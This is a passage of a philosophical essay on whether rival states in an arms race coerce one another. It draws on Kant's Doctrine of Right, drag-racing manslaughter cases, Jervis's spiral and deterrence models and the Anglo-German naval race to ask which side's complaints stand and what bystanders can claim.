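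If Kavka is right, two superpowers could both be justified in coercing each other. This supports Hale's point that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, and the stakes are far higher than in his example of buying peanuts. But it does not follow that every new weapon is justified. A threat to retaliate requires weapons that can survive an attack, so a state whose missiles are vulnerable has a reason to protect them or build more. A state that could already retaliate after any plausible attack needs another justification for building more.

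*The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett, 2024) gives another reason to think that mutual coercion may be less objectionable. Lovett argues that coercion is wrong because it gives one party unreciprocated power over another, as a master has over a slave. If two people have equal power over each other, neither is subordinate. Lovett's example is a loving couple, each of whom could devastate the other by leaving. By the same reasoning, two evenly matched nuclear powers do not subordinate each other, though they can still complain about the danger.

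Arms races are rarely even for long, and Lovett does not think that inequalities of power cancel out over time. If a Viking named Sven enslaves another named Bjørn for twenty years, and Bjørn then rebels and enslaves Sven for the next twenty, they have had equal power over each other across their lives as a whole, but their relationship has hardly been one of equals. Likewise, if A leads an arms race for ten years and B leads it for the next ten, each may have been under the other's power for a decade.

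Lovett also holds that power is weaker the more its holder would lose by using it. A foreman who would lose his job for making workers skip their breaks has less power over them than one whom nobody supervises. For Lovett, power is the ability to affect what others do, not simply the ability to hurt them. A state that could destroy its rival only by bringing about its own destruction may therefore have less power over it than the size of its arsenal suggests. It might get more of what it wants by threatening to cut off the rival's trade, if it could do so with little loss to itself.

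### When mutual does not mean equal

Hale's broad definition has a serious drawback, even for those who accept that racers coerce each other. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026, *Politics, Philosophy & Economics*) objects that if coercion is everywhere, calling an arrangement coercive cannot help us decide which arrangements deserve criticism. Hale counted property as coercive because the state helps owners keep other people away from it. But the state also protects people's bodies, so by Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it, which Zwolinski considers absurd.

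Hale could fairly reply that he never meant the word "coercion" to identify what deserves criticism. He wanted people to stop condemning arrangements just because they were coercive, and to look at what they did for the people living under them. But this doesn't help a government that wants to accuse its rival of coercion. If every party in an arms race coerces every other, the accusation also applies to the government making it.

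Zwolinski is equally critical of libertarians who say voluntary exchange is by definition not coercive, since this will persuade only people who already agree with them about rights. A government makes a similar mistake if it says its weapons cannot coerce anyone because they are defensive. A rival that doubts the weapons are defensive has no reason to accept this.

He proposes accepting that markets are coercive in Hale's descriptive sense and then asking how much the coercion matters. It matters less when people have good alternatives, when their vital interests are safe, and when power is widely spread. A competitive market with a decent safety net does fairly well by these standards, while a company town, where one employer controls most of the jobs, does badly.

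The same standards can show why coercion between two racers may matter much more to one than to the other. Suppose A and B each have a hundred missiles and threaten to retaliate if attacked. A keeps its missiles on submarines that B cannot find, but B keeps its in silos whose locations A knows. A then builds another hundred missiles, each with a 90% chance of destroying a silo. If A used one against each silo in a surprise attack, B would be left with about ten missiles. If B built a hundred more missiles of the same kind, A's submarines would be as safe as before.

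Each side is coercing the other in this example, and they had the same number of missiles before A's buildup. But A could still retaliate if it let B build another hundred. B might lose its ability to retaliate if it did nothing, so it has a much better case for saying that A has left it little choice. A cannot answer B's complaint just by pointing out that B threatens it too.

B's position would improve if it moved its missiles to submarines, or if a reliable ally promised to defend it. The ally's promise would be like a safety net for a worker. Either change would reduce the pressure that A's missiles put on B, even if A kept them all. The number of weapons on each side is therefore a poor measure of the amount of coercion.

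Dividing power among many parties is less likely to help in an arms race than in a market. A worker is better off with ten possible employers than with one because the worker can turn down nine of them. A state can't turn down its armed neighbors, so having ten of them means ten dangers unless some are allies.

How directly the pressure targets the complaining state also seems relevant. Missiles that A built against a third country may frighten B as much as missiles built to destroy B's silos, but B has less reason to complain about them. B has the same alternatives in both cases, so a scale based only on alternatives would miss this difference.

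A state's lack of alternatives may also be partly its own fault. Anderson compares a man who finds someone trapped in a deep hole with a man who dug the hole and pushed the person in. Both have power over the person in the hole, but Anderson is much more concerned about the second man, because he deliberately put someone in his power. Similarly, B cannot blame A for all of its weakness if it chose silos to save money, knowing they would be vulnerable. It can blame A for much more if it chose them because A had stopped other countries from selling it submarines.

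## The view that the racers' complaints cancel but bystanders' do not

When every racer puts pressure on the others, each can answer a complaint by pointing out that the complainer is doing the same thing. Immanuel Kant accepted this answer between parties who choose to live without a common law. He thought they do one another no wrong by fighting, but do wrong in the highest degree by staying in a condition where only force can settle their disputes. In an arms race, this would mean that the racers' complaints against one another cancel, while people outside the race can still complain about all of them. The point about outsiders extends Kant's argument, which was not about bystanders.

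### Kant on staying outside the law

The argument comes from section 42 of Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (1797; translated into English by W. Hastie as *The Science of Right*), a book about what people may force one another to do. Kant described right as the conditions under which each person's freedom of action can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. Right concerns outward conduct, not motives. It also includes an authority to use force, because stopping a violation of freedom protects freedom.

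That authority causes trouble in what Kant called the state of nature, where people may have families and other associations but no court with jurisdiction over everyone. He argued that a person there doesn't have to leave others' possessions alone unless they guarantee to leave his alone too. He doesn't have to wait to be robbed before asking for this guarantee, since he can see in himself how readily people dominate others when they feel stronger. He may therefore use force against people who threaten him merely by being near him with no law to restrain them. They may do the same to him for the same reason. Because the permission is mutual, as if they had agreed to it, neither wrongs the other even if they go to war.

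Hastie's version makes this conclusion conditional. People do one another no wrong "so long as the intention to live and continue in this state" prevails, yet they are "in the highest state of wrong". A more modern translation says they "do wrong in the highest degree by willing to be and to remain" in that state, which makes it clearer that the wrong is something they do, not just a bad situation. Both halves of the argument depend on what the parties intend. Someone who is trying to leave the lawless condition but whose neighbor will not let him is in a different position from two people who are content to stay.

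Kant illustrated the point with an army that accepts a fortress's surrender on agreed terms and then mistreats the garrison as it marches out. That army cannot complain if an enemy later does the same to its soldiers. But Kant added that everyone who behaves like this does wrong in the highest degree, because such conduct destroys the idea of right and overthrows "the rights of men generally". This is the best support in the passage for extending the argument to bystanders, because if the wrong is against people in general, people outside the two armies can object to it too.

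### What kind of wrong cancels

In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein explains Kant's reasoning as a problem of assurance. If you leave my goods alone without any assurance from me that I will leave yours alone, he says, you are letting me treat your belongings as means to my purposes. If I have guard dogs and weapons and you don't, giving in to me may be prudent, but you have no duty to do it.

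On this reading, Kant thought his argument applied however good people might be, so unlike the security dilemma, it does not depend on fear. A good neighbor may respect your property, but without a common authority you would be relying on his goodness, and he on yours. Ripstein concludes that people who take each other's goods in the state of nature commit no "material" wrong, because nobody there has an enforceable right to exclude others. They commit a "formal" wrong, because they choose to remain in a condition in which nobody can have secure rights to anything.

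This reading also faces an objection. Ripstein points out that Kant's argument about assurance covers only rights that people acquire, such as property and contracts. People have a right to their own bodies without acquiring it, whether or not there is a government, and that right allows them to use force against others only to protect themselves. So if two states compete for territory or shipping lanes, their complaints may well cancel, but a state that aims missiles at its rival's cities threatens the lives of the people there, who keep their right to live even if the two governments have no treaty.

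A defender of the cancellation view could answer that each state makes the threat only to protect its own people, which the right to one's body permits. This is a reasonable defense of weapons that can stop an attacker, but a much less convincing one for weapons that would kill children and others who threaten nobody. The objection therefore narrows the view without refuting it. The two governments may have no complaint against each other, but each may still be wronging the other's people, many of whom have no more say in the race than people in a neutral country.

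### Standing armies and the duty to leave

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant applied similar ideas to the armies of his own time. He argued that standing armies should in time disappear, and included this among the essay's preliminary articles, which list things states should stop doing if they want a lasting peace. Kant argued that an army always ready to fight constantly threatens other states and spurs them to outdo one another in numbers, without limit. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and states start wars to be rid of the expense. He also thought that hiring people to kill or be killed treated them as tools. He made an exception for citizens who voluntarily train periodically to defend their country.

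Under this article, every state that keeps a standing army is at fault, whoever raised one first. The article does not require a state to disarm at once or alone. Such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with section 42, under which nobody owes restraint to people who offer none in return. The exception for part-time citizen soldiers also allows defenses that do little to frighten a neighbor, like Jervis's bars on the windows.

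Section 42 does require people who cannot avoid living side by side to leave the state of nature and accept common laws and courts. Two sections later, Kant wrote that nations and states, like individuals, can never be safe from one another's violence without such laws. Individuals may even force one another to join a state, which Ripstein explains is consistent with the freedom of anyone who resists because it secures their rights too. Kant did not extend this permission to states. As Ripstein notes, Kant thought each state could withdraw from any alliance that threatened to draw it into other members' disputes, and the league he proposed was voluntary.

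For states in an arms race, the duty to leave is therefore mainly a duty to seek limits that bind all of them, and to accept such limits when a rival offers them on fair terms. A government that builds weapons while it seeks a treaty may be doing all that Kant requires of it. But if it hopes the talks will fail, it is doing wrong in the highest degree, even if its rival is doing the same.

Later in the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant wrote that a state can threaten another by being the first to prepare for war, and that this gives the threatened state a right to act first. That seems to give at least one racer a complaint, which complicates the idea that racers are always in the same position. Perhaps section 42 describes only parties who are equally content to stay outside the law, and so does not cover a state that arms against a neighbor seeking a settlement. But Kant did not say this, and a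 government that wanted to accuse its rival could quote the later passage with some justification.

### Two racers and a bystander

Suppose A and B are racing to build missiles and C is an unarmed country between them. C has threatened no one, but fallout from a war between A and B would kill many of its people. The view applies to the four possible complaints as follows.

| Complaint | If A and B both mean to go on racing | If A offers a fair limit that both can check, and B refuses |
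|---|---|---|
| A against B | Cancels with B's complaint | Stands |
| B against A | Cancels with A's complaint | Fails, or is much weaker |
| C against A | Stands | Stands, but A has a better defense |
| C against B | Stands | Stands, and is stronger |

In the middle column, B can reply to A that A poses the same danger to B and has no intention of stopping. Neither racer can say this to C. If each arsenal adds a one-in-a-hundred chance per decade of an accident that would devastate C, then C faces a chance of about two in a hundred per decade, and the fact that A and B are equally to blame does not reduce it.

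In the last column, A no longer intends to stay in the lawless condition, so Kant's reason for saying that B does not wrong A no longer applies. The offer has to be real, because a proposal under which A kept its missiles and B gave up its own would only show that A wanted to win the race. Even a fair offer does not remove the danger from the missiles A already has, so C can still complain about them.

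The table also simplifies C's position. A country that sells uranium to both sides or lets A put missiles on its soil has some part in the race, and its complaint is weaker to that extent. But a child living in A's capital belongs in C's row, whatever A's government has done.

Kant's view implies that C may demand that A and B accept a common law, but a small country can rarely make great powers do so. Bystanders have more recourse if the racers are companies under one government, because they can take the companies to court.

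### Drag races in court

Judges have faced a similar problem in drag racing cases, where two drivers endanger each other and everyone else on the road. The main question is whether a surviving driver is criminally responsible when the rival's car crashes and kills someone. If the table is right, the answer should depend on whether the person killed was the rival or a bystander.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961) seems at first to support cancellation. Root had accepted a challenge from another driver, Hall, to race at night on a rural highway, and they reached 70 to 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. As they approached a bridge, Hall tried to pass Root in a no-passing zone, drove head-on into a truck and died. A jury found Root guilty of involuntary manslaughter, but the court reversed the conviction.

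The court, however, held that manslaughter requires a more direct cause than Root's driving, since nothing Root did had "forced" Hall to swerve into the other lane. It did not base its decision on Hall having been just as reckless as Root. The judges contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a racer cut sharply in front of another and drove him off the road into a tree. Justice Eagen dissented, calling Hall's attempt to pass "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation", which Root had helped to create. He also argued that under the majority's rule Root would have escaped responsibility even if the truck driver had died instead. If he was right about that, *Root* does not protect bystanders either, so it is poor evidence for the view that only the racers' complaints cancel.

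An Oregon case supports that view much more clearly. Toby Petersen raced Richard Wille down a residential street in Portland. Petersen was ahead but slowed down and stopped at an intersection. Wille went past him through a stop sign, and a truck hit Wille's car, killing him and his passenger, Daniel Warren. In *State v. Petersen* (1974), a majority of the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld Petersen's conviction for Warren's death, reasoning that street racing is equally reckless whoever dies. The majority also cited an 1846 English case in which two men raced horse-drawn carts and both were guilty of manslaughter when one of them ran somebody over.

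Chief Judge Schwab dissented. He thought that people who knowingly and voluntarily join in something reckless should not be criminally responsible for one another's deaths, but should all be responsible if they kill someone who was not taking part. He compared the racers to two fishermen who encourage each other to take a small boat out in a storm, and asked whether we would say that one had caused the other's death if the other drowned. Schwab counted Warren as a participant because there was evidence that Warren had first suggested racing. In *State v. Petersen* (1974), the Oregon Supreme Court adopted Schwab's dissent and reversed the manslaughter conviction.

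Iowa's highest court took the opposite view of the racers. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *State v. McFadden* (1982), Michael McFadden had raced an acquaintance, Matthew Sulgrove, along a city street in Des Moines. Sulgrove lost control at about 80 miles an hour and crossed into oncoming traffic, where he hit a car carrying a six-year-old girl, Faith Ellis. Both he and the girl died. McFadden's car touched neither of the others, but a judge convicted him of involuntary manslaughter for both deaths, and the court upheld both convictions. (It sent the case back for new sentences because the trial judge had not given reasons for the original ones.)

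The conviction for Ellis's death matches the table's prediction. Iowa had already allowed a similar charge in *State v. Youngblut* (1965), in which a rival's car had struck and killed a bystander. The conviction for Sulgrove's death is evidence against cancellation. The Iowa Supreme Court held that Sulgrove's own voluntary and reckless part in the race did not prevent McFadden's conviction, and rejected Pennsylvania's requirement of a more direct cause. The court did note that McFadden might have shared Sulgrove's guilt for killing Ellis, whereas Sulgrove had no guilt to share for his own death because the statute covered only the death of "another person". McFadden's conviction for Sulgrove's death therefore had to rest on McFadden's own driving.

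*McFadden* may damage the Kantian view less than it seems to. Kant's claim was about what the parties can say to each other, but a prosecutor brings a criminal charge for the public, not for the victim. Eagen had made much the same point in *Root* when he wrote that racing harms the people of the state. Iowa could consistently punish McFadden for Sulgrove's death and still hold that Sulgrove, had he survived with injuries, would have had little to reproach McFadden for.

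Schwab's reasoning also differs from Kant's in relying on consent. Schwab excused the surviving driver because the dead one had chosen the danger, whereas Kant required only that each party claim the same freedom as the other and intend to keep it. A state that joins an arms race reluctantly has not consented to the danger as a drag racer has, so it would keep more of its complaint on Schwab's view than on Kant's, unless it came to like being in the race.

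Both Petersen and McFadden said that they had dropped out before the crash. Petersen had in fact stopped, but the Oregon Court of Appeals noted that the drivers had not agreed on a finish line, and quoted an earlier ruling that a racer cannot turn off liability "like a light switch". McFadden's lawyer argued that he had begun to slow down between two hillcrests 1,126 feet apart. Cars going 60 to 80 miles an hour cover that distance in roughly ten to thirteen seconds, and the Iowa judges thought this too little time for Sulgrove to notice and slow down as well. They accepted that the result might be different if a driver withdrew and his rival kept racing after seeing him do so. Arms races have no finish line either, and a state that stops building does less for bystanders if it stops quietly than if it lets its rival know in time to stop too.

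### Pressure that a racer helped to create

A and B cannot tell C that C is doing the same thing, though each can say that the other forced it to build. That may excuse them if it is true, but each helped create the pressure it complains of.

McFadden also argued that Sulgrove had been driving dangerously before they met and would have crashed anyway. The court found enough evidence that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once he was competing with McFadden. Likewise, a participant in an arms race that blames its rival has to show how much the rival would have built without provocation, which can partly be calculated for the Cold War.

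Criminal lawyers call the general problem "causing the conditions of one's own defense." Robinson (1985), in an article with that title, discussed a driver whose camper has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. The driver then burns a strip of land as a firebreak. Deliberately burning land is normally arson, but someone who does it to stop a worse fire can usually plead necessity. Should this driver lose that defense for having started the forest fire?

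Robinson found that several American jurisdictions would deny the defense to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even blamelessly. He thought this was plainly wrong, since a driver who could not have known about the muffler is no more to blame than a stranger who sets the same firebreak. Other jurisdictions denied the defense only to people who were at fault. Robinson thought this better but still too crude, because it was unclear whether the fault had to concern the muffler, the spark, the forest fire or the danger to a town. The rule would also treat a careless driver like one who started the fire on purpose to have an excuse for burning the land. He thought courts should ask how culpable people were with regard to the later offense when they created the conditions for it.

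Other theorists separate the two acts completely. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, argued that there is no deep puzzle here, because someone can be blameless for an act but culpable for having made it necessary. According to Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, most criminal theorists would let people use a defense they had contrived but would punish them for contriving it. The law more often denies them the defense, on the principle that they have "unclean hands".

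Suppose that A starts building missiles in year one, knowing that B will probably respond. By year ten B has so many missiles that A would be in danger if it stopped. On the unclean-hands approach, A cannot tell C in year ten that B is forcing it to build. On the theorists' approach A can, but C may reply that A is to blame for what it did in year one and for the foreseeable dangers that followed.

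The theorists' approach seems better suited to an arms race. Under it, A's government need not leave its people defenseless because of what an earlier government did, but it cannot begin its account of the race in year ten, as governments usually prefer to do. If A is to blame for year one, it has a stronger reason than an innocent state to propose limits and to accept some of the burden they impose.

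How much blame A deserves for year one depends on what its leaders had in mind. They were most to blame if they provoked B in order to justify a buildup they already wanted, and less to blame if they only ignored a risk they recognized. If they should have seen that their missiles would frighten B but didn't, they were careless, as Butterfield thought leaders nearly always are. If nobody could have foreseen B's response, they were like the driver who could not have known about the muffler.

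B's response may also have been excessive. In Robinson's example, a passenger pushes someone to board a bus first, and that person then shoots at him. Under some statutes the passenger who pushed would have no right of self-defense, which Robinson considers far too harsh. Similarly, if A carelessly builds ten missiles and B responds with a thousand, A's fault in building the ten does not oblige it to tolerate the thousand. Most of the statutes that deny self-defense to someone who starts a fight restore it if he withdraws and makes this clear to the other person. This gives a state that started a race another reason to announce that it is willing to stop.

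A racer's plea to C may resemble duress more than self-defense, since C has not attacked anyone. Many jurisdictions deny the defense of duress to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to be coerced. Someone who joins a violent gang, for example, might not be able to plead duress if its members later force him to commit a robbery. The same objection applies to a racer that joined when it had a safe way to stay out. Staying out is usually easier for a company considering a dangerous line of business than for a state with a hostile neighbor.

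C may have a complaint even if A has a good plea. Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank. Kant thought no court should punish the man, because no penalty could frighten him more than drowning does. But he denied that necessity could make the act lawful, since the victim had done his attacker no harm. C is in the victim's position. A could show that nobody should punish it for building missiles and still have wronged C by building them.

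### Latecomers and protectors

The best reply on a racer's behalf is that some racers did nothing to create the pressure. Suppose A builds a thousand missiles while B has none and has done nothing to provoke them. If B then builds two hundred, it can tell C that it had no part in creating the danger it was responding to. The reasoning that protects Robinson's blameless driver applies even more clearly to B, because B did not create the danger even by accident.

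This reply is strong for B's first missiles but weakens as the race goes on. If A answers B's two hundred missiles with another hundred, and B then builds a hundred more and blames A's latest batch, B is responding in part to an effect of its own buildup. That does not make B as responsible as A. If B needed all two hundred missiles to be safe, A's reaction to them was mostly A's fault, but if a hundred would have been enough, B helped to create the next round.

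A racer may also say that it joined only to protect others. If C asked A for protection because B was threatening to invade, C can hardly complain that A built the weapons needed to provide it. Here A is claiming that it made C better off, which is more than an excuse. But C's request doesn't remove the complaint of another country, D, that asked for nothing and lies in the path of the same fallout. C also still has a complaint if A builds far more than C's protection requires.

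B can also claim, perhaps sincerely, to be protecting someone. To judge either racer's claim, C would have to ask whether the racer gives the people it protects any say in what it builds. C would also have to ask whether the racer would accept a limit that kept those people just as safe but did not leave it ahead of its rival, since refusing would mean it was racing at least partly for itself.

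## The view that one side is the coercer

A side that rejects a fair limit because it wants to stay ahead is in a different position from a rival that would accept one. Many people think most arms races have one side of each kind, and that the two look alike only because both build weapons and call them defensive. Suppose A wants to take a province from B. A can end the race by giving up its ambition, but B can end it only by giving up the province.

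Unlike most participants in arms races, a state like A also makes a demand that its weapons support. B can truthfully say that A is trying to coerce it into handing over the province, and that it is building missiles to avoid giving in, though it can't truthfully say that A wanted it to build them.

### The deterrence and spiral models

Jervis gave the best-known account of the disagreement in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching note based on the book, presents the two models as opposite explanations of how well-meant policies lead to war.

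In the deterrence model, concessions can lead to war. B gives A something in the hope of satisfying it, but A concludes that its threats frightened B and asks for more. When B later refuses, A doesn't believe B's warnings and may go far enough to start a war. B should therefore have stood firm from the beginning. On this model, A is the source of the race, and B's buildup is a necessary response to a state that wants to gain at B's expense.

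In the spiral model, B threatens or punishes A and expects A to behave better, but A becomes frightened or angry and more willing to use force. B decides that the first punishment was too mild and tries a harsher one. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way, so conciliation is safer than threats. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the spiral model shows how states that seek only security can still fuel competition.

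Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the American theorists who favored each approach really disagreed about what the Soviet Union intended, not about morality or how international politics works. He also criticized the spiral theorists for assuming, without giving much evidence, that Soviet leaders were basically content with the status quo. If he was right, who is coercing whom is largely a question of fact.

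However, the facts are hard to establish. Jervis pointed out that an observer using one eye cannot tell a nearby golf ball from a basketball much farther away, because both can make the same pattern on the retina. Governments often face a similar difficulty in reading a rival's intentions. Even Winston Churchill, who was right about the Nazis, did not reach his view by examining each of their actions with an open mind.

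A government's sincerity does little to show which side is the coercer either, since it may honestly believe that its rival forced it to arm even if the rival was mostly responding to it. According to the MIT note, leaders tend to underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, to believe that the other side's behavior compelled it, and to assume that the other side knows this. They then mistake the hostility they provoked for malice. The note adds that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, such as "neurotic Wilhelmine states", which forget each act of aggression as soon as they have committed it.

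### Security and greed

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, separated whether an adversary is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security, from whether it is insecure. The deterrence model assumes an adversary that is greedy and secure, while the spiral model assumes one that is insecure but not greedy. Glaser thought that both models overlooked an important kind of state, one that is both greedy and insecure.

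He avoided the more usual term "status quo power" because a state that does not want more territory might still start a war to protect itself. A state that tries to seize territory is also not necessarily greedy in his sense, since it may want the territory as a buffer.

A greedy and insecure state can be a coercer and still have a fair complaint. It may threaten its neighbor to get a province while having good reason to fear the neighbor's army. Glaser also noted that such a state may exaggerate its insecurity because it does not see that its own greed drove other states to ally against it. In that case the alliance does threaten the state, but the state caused much of the danger itself.

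The distinction also matters for policy. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) says that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but that there is no such simple answer for an insecure one. Threats that restrain its greed may also increase its fear.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete for the means to security. If he is right, a state that wants only safety will usually arm much as a greedy one does. Some states may still be greedy, but anyone who accuses a rival of greed needs evidence besides the rival's weapons.

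### Fault within a spiral

Some spirals contain a coercer, although the spiral model is often taken to mean that nobody is to blame. Van Evera distinguishes spirals by their causes in *Three Types of Spirals*.

In a tragic spiral, a state protects itself in a way that it knows will threaten its rival and probably provoke a hostile response, because it sees no other way to be safe. The rival responds as expected, and neither side has misunderstood anything. Neither state is a coercer in Nozick's sense, because the danger to the rival is only a side effect. Van Evera prefers to call these cases "security dilemma" conflicts and keep the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception.

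Other spirals begin because a government wrongly believes that rivals give in to threats. It threatens a rival on purpose, the rival becomes more hostile, and the government concludes that it was too gentle. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, the American general Curtis LeMay and the Japanese leader Hideki Tojo. Such a government is at least trying to coerce its rival, and the rival can accuse it of that even if the threat fails. The rival also has a good excuse for arming if it could not otherwise have withstood the threat.

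A government can also start a spiral by misreading what its rival cares about. When American troops approached the Yalu River, on China's border with North Korea, in 1950, American leaders did not realize that China considered it vital to keep them away. Van Evera traces such mistakes partly to governments that don't see themselves as a threat, and partly to national histories that play down past aggression. The government causes the first injury by accident, so it is careless rather than coercive. But it is likely to think its rival's anger is unprovoked and respond with greater hostility. If it then threatens the rival to make it back down, it becomes a coercer, while believing that it is only defending itself.

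The two sides may also have different reasons for taking part in a spiral. A may make threats because it expects B to yield, while B arms because it sees no safer course. In that case, only A is trying to coerce. So someone who accuses one side of coercion only has to show that it used threats to get its way and the other side did not, even if it has no wish to conquer anybody.

### Who moved first

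People usually decide which side is the coercer by asking who moved first, who wants to gain, who would lose least by stopping, or who refused acceptable terms. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War shows how much the answer can depend on which question they ask.

Britain had the world's strongest navy when Germany decided at the end of the 1890s to build a large battle fleet. Over the next decade, Britain concentrated more of its ships near home and introduced the dreadnought, a type of battleship that made older ones seem obsolete. Germany then built dreadnoughts too. The two governments held talks in 1912 but did not agree on limits. As the foreword to *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold 2023) notes, Britain won the competition in battleships, but war still broke out.

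The argument for asking who moved first is that a state cannot react to something that has not happened yet. In the usual account of the naval race, which Rose describes in *Between Empire and Continent*, Germany started the race by building a battle fleet, and Britain had no choice but to respond.

Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who ran the German program, disagreed. His *England and the German Fleet* (1920) concentrated on what Britain did in 1904 and 1905. Britain massed its ships against Germany, and Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the navy could strike before the other side had time to read in the newspapers that war had been declared. Tirpitz thought the German fleet was still too small to justify this. He also wrote that Britain had forced dreadnoughts on Germany and every other naval power.

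But Germany had already planned a large fleet. According to a draft memo reprinted in the Imperial Naval Office's *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), the German battle fleet had one-third the strength of Britain's, and new legislation would bring it to two-thirds. British leaders could respond before Germany had built all those ships.

Tirpitz could have answered that the British fleet existed long before the German one. The main weakness of asking who moved first is that the answer depends on when the account starts. Germany moved first if it starts in 1900, but was responding to Britain if it starts earlier, when the British navy could already cut off German trade.

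Moving first also does not prove that a state caused its rival's later actions. Rose reports that several naval historians have challenged the idea that Britain was simply reacting to Germany. They think British naval policy owed much to a shortage of money after the Boer War, inventions such as the torpedo and the submarine, and a desire to stay ahead of all modern fleets, especially those of France and the United States. If they are right, Britain might have built many of the same ships without provocation from Germany.

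### Who wants to gain

People usually mean something closer to "the side that wants to gain" when they call one side the aggressor. If A wants something that belongs to B and B only wants to keep it, the race would probably end once A no longer wanted it. Wanting it also explains why A would make threats.

Germany does badly by this test, though fear also influenced its plans. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a private letter of 1896, Tirpitz expected Britain to take Germany's colonies, destroy its trade worldwide and damage its coasts in a war. But he also wanted a fleet for political purposes. He called naval power the only "politically versatile" kind, and predicted that a few modern squadrons would suddenly win Germany respect in London "in all matters". He wrote that he would welcome a greater humiliation than Germany had just suffered over the Transvaal, in southern Africa,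 if it persuaded the German parliament to pay for ships.

By 1912 some German leaders hoped to gain a great deal. *Doomed to failure* (Röhl, 2014) describes how Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser that an agreement with Britain would bring Germany "a great colonial empire", including the Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo. It would also divide Britain from France and Russia. The Kaiser was jubilant and imagined himself as the leader of a "United States of Europe".

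These ambitions make Germany look like one of Glaser's greedy and insecure states. But Glaser cautioned that evidence of German expansionism alone does not refute the spiral model, since Germany may have wanted to expand because it was insecure. Historians have also not settled what the fleet was for. Ganz, in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy*, notes that many stress domestic politics but also see the navy as the instrument of an expansionist foreign policy, and he leaves open whether Tirpitz meant it to deter Britain or eventually to fight it.

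The test also favours states that already have what they want. Skold treats competitions of this kind as unequal, with one state trying to keep a dominant position and another trying to take its place. Britain had the largest empire, so it could be content with the status quo, while Tirpitz could describe his aim as "equal rights". A state that wants to change an arrangement is not always greedy, because the arrangement may be unfair. But Germany's hopes of acquiring the colonies of Portugal, the Netherlands and Belgium weakened its complaint about its position. Those countries had done nothing to hold Germany back, and the people who lived in the colonies had an even better reason to object.

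### Who can best afford to stop

Even without knowing what a state's leaders privately want, observers can often judge whether it could safely stop. This test is especially useful for judging excuses, because a state that could have stopped safely and did not cannot credibly claim that it had no choice.

Grey made an argument of this kind when he told the king that German naval superiority would expose Britain to conquest, but British superiority would bring no army nearer to Berlin. If Germany had stopped building battleships, it would still have had its army to protect it from invasion. If Britain had stopped and let Germany overtake it, it might have lost its independence. Grey's argument implies that giving up the race would have been much less dangerous for Germany than for Britain.

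The 1900 memo supports Grey, because its plan depended on the danger he described. The naval officials wrote that Britain lacked an army to protect its mainland if the home fleet lost. They thought a German fleet able to take on the home fleet would keep Germany safe from attack, because Britain would fear losing its fleet and being left unprotected. British leaders could therefore understand the German fleet correctly and still feel threatened by it. The officials also expected that Britain could not expand its navy as fast as Germany because it would have to replace so many old ships.

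Jervis answered that Grey was only half right, since British sea power let Britain threaten German trade and colonies in any quarrel. Tirpitz's letter shows that this danger was serious. He thought Britain could close the North Sea and the Baltic, and that Germany would have to capitulate without French help. Stopping would therefore have left Germany dependent on Britain's goodwill for its overseas trade, a real disadvantage that British leaders tended to overlook. Still, losing colonies and trade is not as bad as being conquered, so Jervis's answer weakens Grey's argument but does not refute it.

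The answer may also be different for the next few ships than for the whole race. If Germany's fleet had been two-thirds as strong as Britain's, Britain's would still have been 50 percent stronger than Germany's. Britain could probably have gone without a few battleships and remained safe, provided that Germany didn't use the time to catch up, but it could not have stopped building altogether.

This test's main weakness is that a state can be strong enough to stop arming without having done anything to start the race. Suppose a weak state threatens a much stronger neighbor to get a province, and the neighbor arms more heavily than it needs to. The neighbor has a poor excuse for its extra weapons, but the weak state is still the one making threats. Jervis also warned that a state that makes itself safe by becoming more powerful than others can then exploit them. Britain's navy made Britain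 safer partly by making Germany more vulnerable.

### Who refused acceptable terms

A government's response to an offer can reveal more than its speeches do. If it turns down terms that would have kept it safe, it probably wanted something besides safety. But it is hard to tell which terms would have kept it safe. A government can make an offer it knows its rival must refuse, and a rival with peaceful aims may refuse a fair offer because it doubts the other side will keep its word.

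In February 1912 Lord Haldane, the British minister of war, went to Berlin for talks. A July 1915 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, summarizes a German semi-official account of the talks. Germany proposed that if either country became "engaged in war", the other would be at least benevolently neutral and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain thought this went too far and offered instead to declare that it would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and belonged to no combination that aimed at one.

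The British had a good reason to refuse the German wording. As reported, it applied no matter who had started the war, so it could have obliged Britain to stand aside while Germany attacked France. The British wording would have protected Germany from an unprovoked attack and left Britain free to help a victim of one. But Germany would have had to rely on Britain's judgment about who had provoked whom, in a Europe where France and Russia were allies. Germany could reasonably have wanted a stronger promise, though not one that covered its own aggression.

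German leaders also disagreed about why Britain was negotiating. According to Röhl, Tirpitz suspected that Britain wanted only to wreck his fleet program. The Kaiser thought that Britain had agreed to talk purely out of fear of the fleet. Van Evera blames this belief for spirals of failed threats, and it gave the Kaiser a reason to keep building ships while Germany negotiated.

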